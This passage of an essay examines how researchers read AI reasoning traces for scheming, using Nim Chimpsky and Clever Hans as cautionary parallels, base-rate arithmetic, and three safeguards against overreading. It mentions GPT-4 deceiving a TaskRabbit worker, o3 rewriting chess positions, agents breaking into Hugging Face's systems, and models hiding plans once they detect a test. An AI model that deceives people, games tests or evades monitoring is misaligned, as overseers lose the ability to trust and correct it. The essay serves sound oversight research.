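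The attempts seemed to go well at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Observers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might instead have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, reported that Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs.

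Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and at first hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. Terrace filmed Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted what Nim signed. After many hours with the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Something similar had happened decades earlier with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. The horse's trainer was unknowingly signalling when to stop by breathing out.

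Nim once produced a string of 16 signs that began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". The charitable translation "Please give me the orange to eat" was probably right about what Nim wanted. But the string had no sentence structure, and Terrace suspected that Nim had learned that signing frantically brought the food sooner. The observers read more into the signs than was there, which is a subtler error than finding meaning in random words. A reader of a trace could likewise be right that "vantage" relates to being tested but wrong to translate it as a complete thought about deceiving the testers.

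Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has relied too much on striking anecdotes, and that many studies lack control conditions and a clear account of what would count as scheming. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which is similar to how Nim's trainers helped him.

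Another study counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the same study's claim that o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games. They want better evidence because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

The comparison with Nim has limits. Language models, unlike Nim, can produce grammatical sentences, and researchers can rerun a model with one word of its trace changed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 also did harm in the real world, so an investigator who suspects a plan in their traces has more evidence than a suggestive phrase. But a researcher who prompts a model, picks the most alarming trace and then interprets it is still in a similar position to Nim's trainers.

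### Twenty plans in a thousand traces

Even a careful reader's findings can be mostly wrong if what she is looking for is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 traces contain a real plan to do something forbidden. The reader finds a plan in 90% of those, which gives 18 true findings. She also finds a plan in 10% of the other 980 traces, which gives 98 false ones. Only 18 of her 116 findings, or about 16%, are right.

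The result depends much more on how often she finds plans that aren't there than on how many real ones she misses:

| | True findings | False findings | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| She finds every real plan | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| She finds a plan in only 1% of the other traces | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| Half of the traces contain a plan | 450 | 50 | 90% |

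The last row describes the same reader with the same skill. If she is investigating agents already known to have broken into a company's systems, plans may be common in their traces, and she can rely on her readings much more than in routine monitoring.

A reader can still be useful even if only 16% of the traces she flags contain real plans. She has narrowed 1,000 traces to 116 that other people can examine more closely, and kept 18 of the 20 real plans among them. The danger is in treating her first reading as final, for example by reporting that 11.6% of a model's traces contain forbidden plans when the true figure is 2%.

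### Three safeguards and what they cost

The most direct way to measure overreading is to give the reader text that contains no plan. Researchers could take another 1,000 traces, shuffle their words or sentences, and mix them with the real ones. If the reader behaves as in the example, she will find plans in about 100 of the shuffled traces. Most of her 116 findings in the real traces would then probably be false. The difference of 16 is small enough to be due to chance, so researchers would need more traces before concluding that the model had any plans.

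The shuffled text has to look like a real trace. Nobody would mistake shuffled English for a normal trace, so a reader might dismiss it and still overread the real ones. Shuffled text can more easily pass for o3's strangest phrases, which are already disordered. For traces in clear English, a better control is a trace that the model wrote for a different task, much like the swapped search records.

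Shuffling can also make a real translation look like overreading. Suppose a model writes "zum 4" and "zum 7" to mark two doubtful steps. The notes mean the same in either order, so a reader would correctly interpret the real and shuffled notes in the same way. Researchers who expected her interpretations to differ would wrongly conclude that the notes had no meaning. A control should therefore destroy whatever is supposed to carry the meaning, which here is the match between the numbers and the doubtful steps.

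A second safeguard is to have several people translate the same traces without seeing one another's work or knowing what anyone suspects the model of. Suppose two readers each perform like the one in the example and make their mistakes independently. Both will find a plan in about 16 of the 20 real cases and in about 10 of the others, so the findings they share are right about 62% of the time. But if shared habits of interpretation lead them to overread in the same places, the second reader adds nothing, and their shared findings are right only 16% of the time.

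Readers often make the same mistakes. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people a model's reasoning traces for simple arithmetic problems and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers had found the right answer by deleting each sentence in turn and letting the model continue. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but the most popular choice was right on only 40% of those questions.

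This is good evidence that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it doesn't mean the participants misunderstood what they read. In the published example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and without it the model wrote a different next sentence. People could understand every word of the trace and still not guess that a remark like this would affect the wording of what followed.

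Automated readers can disagree even about simple questions, such as whether a reasoning trace acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automated methods for judging this on the same 10,276 cases. The share of traces judged to acknowledge the hint differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between methods. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If such methods can't agree about whether a trace mentions a hint, a translation that relies on only one of them deserves little confidence.

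Independent translation can miss real meanings, because some are hard to see and only one reader may find them. If two readers each notice half of the real plans, both will notice only about a quarter of them. Keeping translators blind can also deprive them of context they need. Someone who didn't know the rules of the card puzzle would have had little chance of working out what Mythos 5 meant by "+2" and "FULL". It is better to tell translators everything about the task without mentioning the suspicion.

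The third safeguard is to write down what a translation predicts before looking at new evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a warehouse model uses the phrase "quiet ledger" to mean that it will alter the ledger before the owner's next count. She could predict that the model will alter the ledger in at least 25 of 50 new runs where the phrase appears and the owner announces a count, and in at most five of 50 similar runs with no count. If the model never alters the ledger, she has to change the translation or give it up. Without a fixed prediction, she could easily keep it by charitably assuming that the model, as a rational schemer, had noticed the test and waited.

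Sometimes the scheming model really has detected the test. A model can also write down a plan and then drop it, so a prediction based on a correct translation may fail. This safeguard will miss some real plans, especially those of a model that can detect when people are watching. Researchers can miss fewer of them by predicting something closer to the phrase's meaning than an action, such as whether the model starts to work out what the owner will check.

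Translators also need to be free to revise their translations. The reader of "zum" found a good translation only after the tenth trace contradicted her first one. She can revise as often as she likes, provided she tests the final version on traces she hasn't yet used. With access to the model, she can generate as many new traces as she needs. An investigator with only 1,300 transcripts has to set some aside at the start. If she sets aside 300, a word that occurs ten times will probably lose two or three of its uses, and the remaining seven or eight may not be enough to work out what it means.
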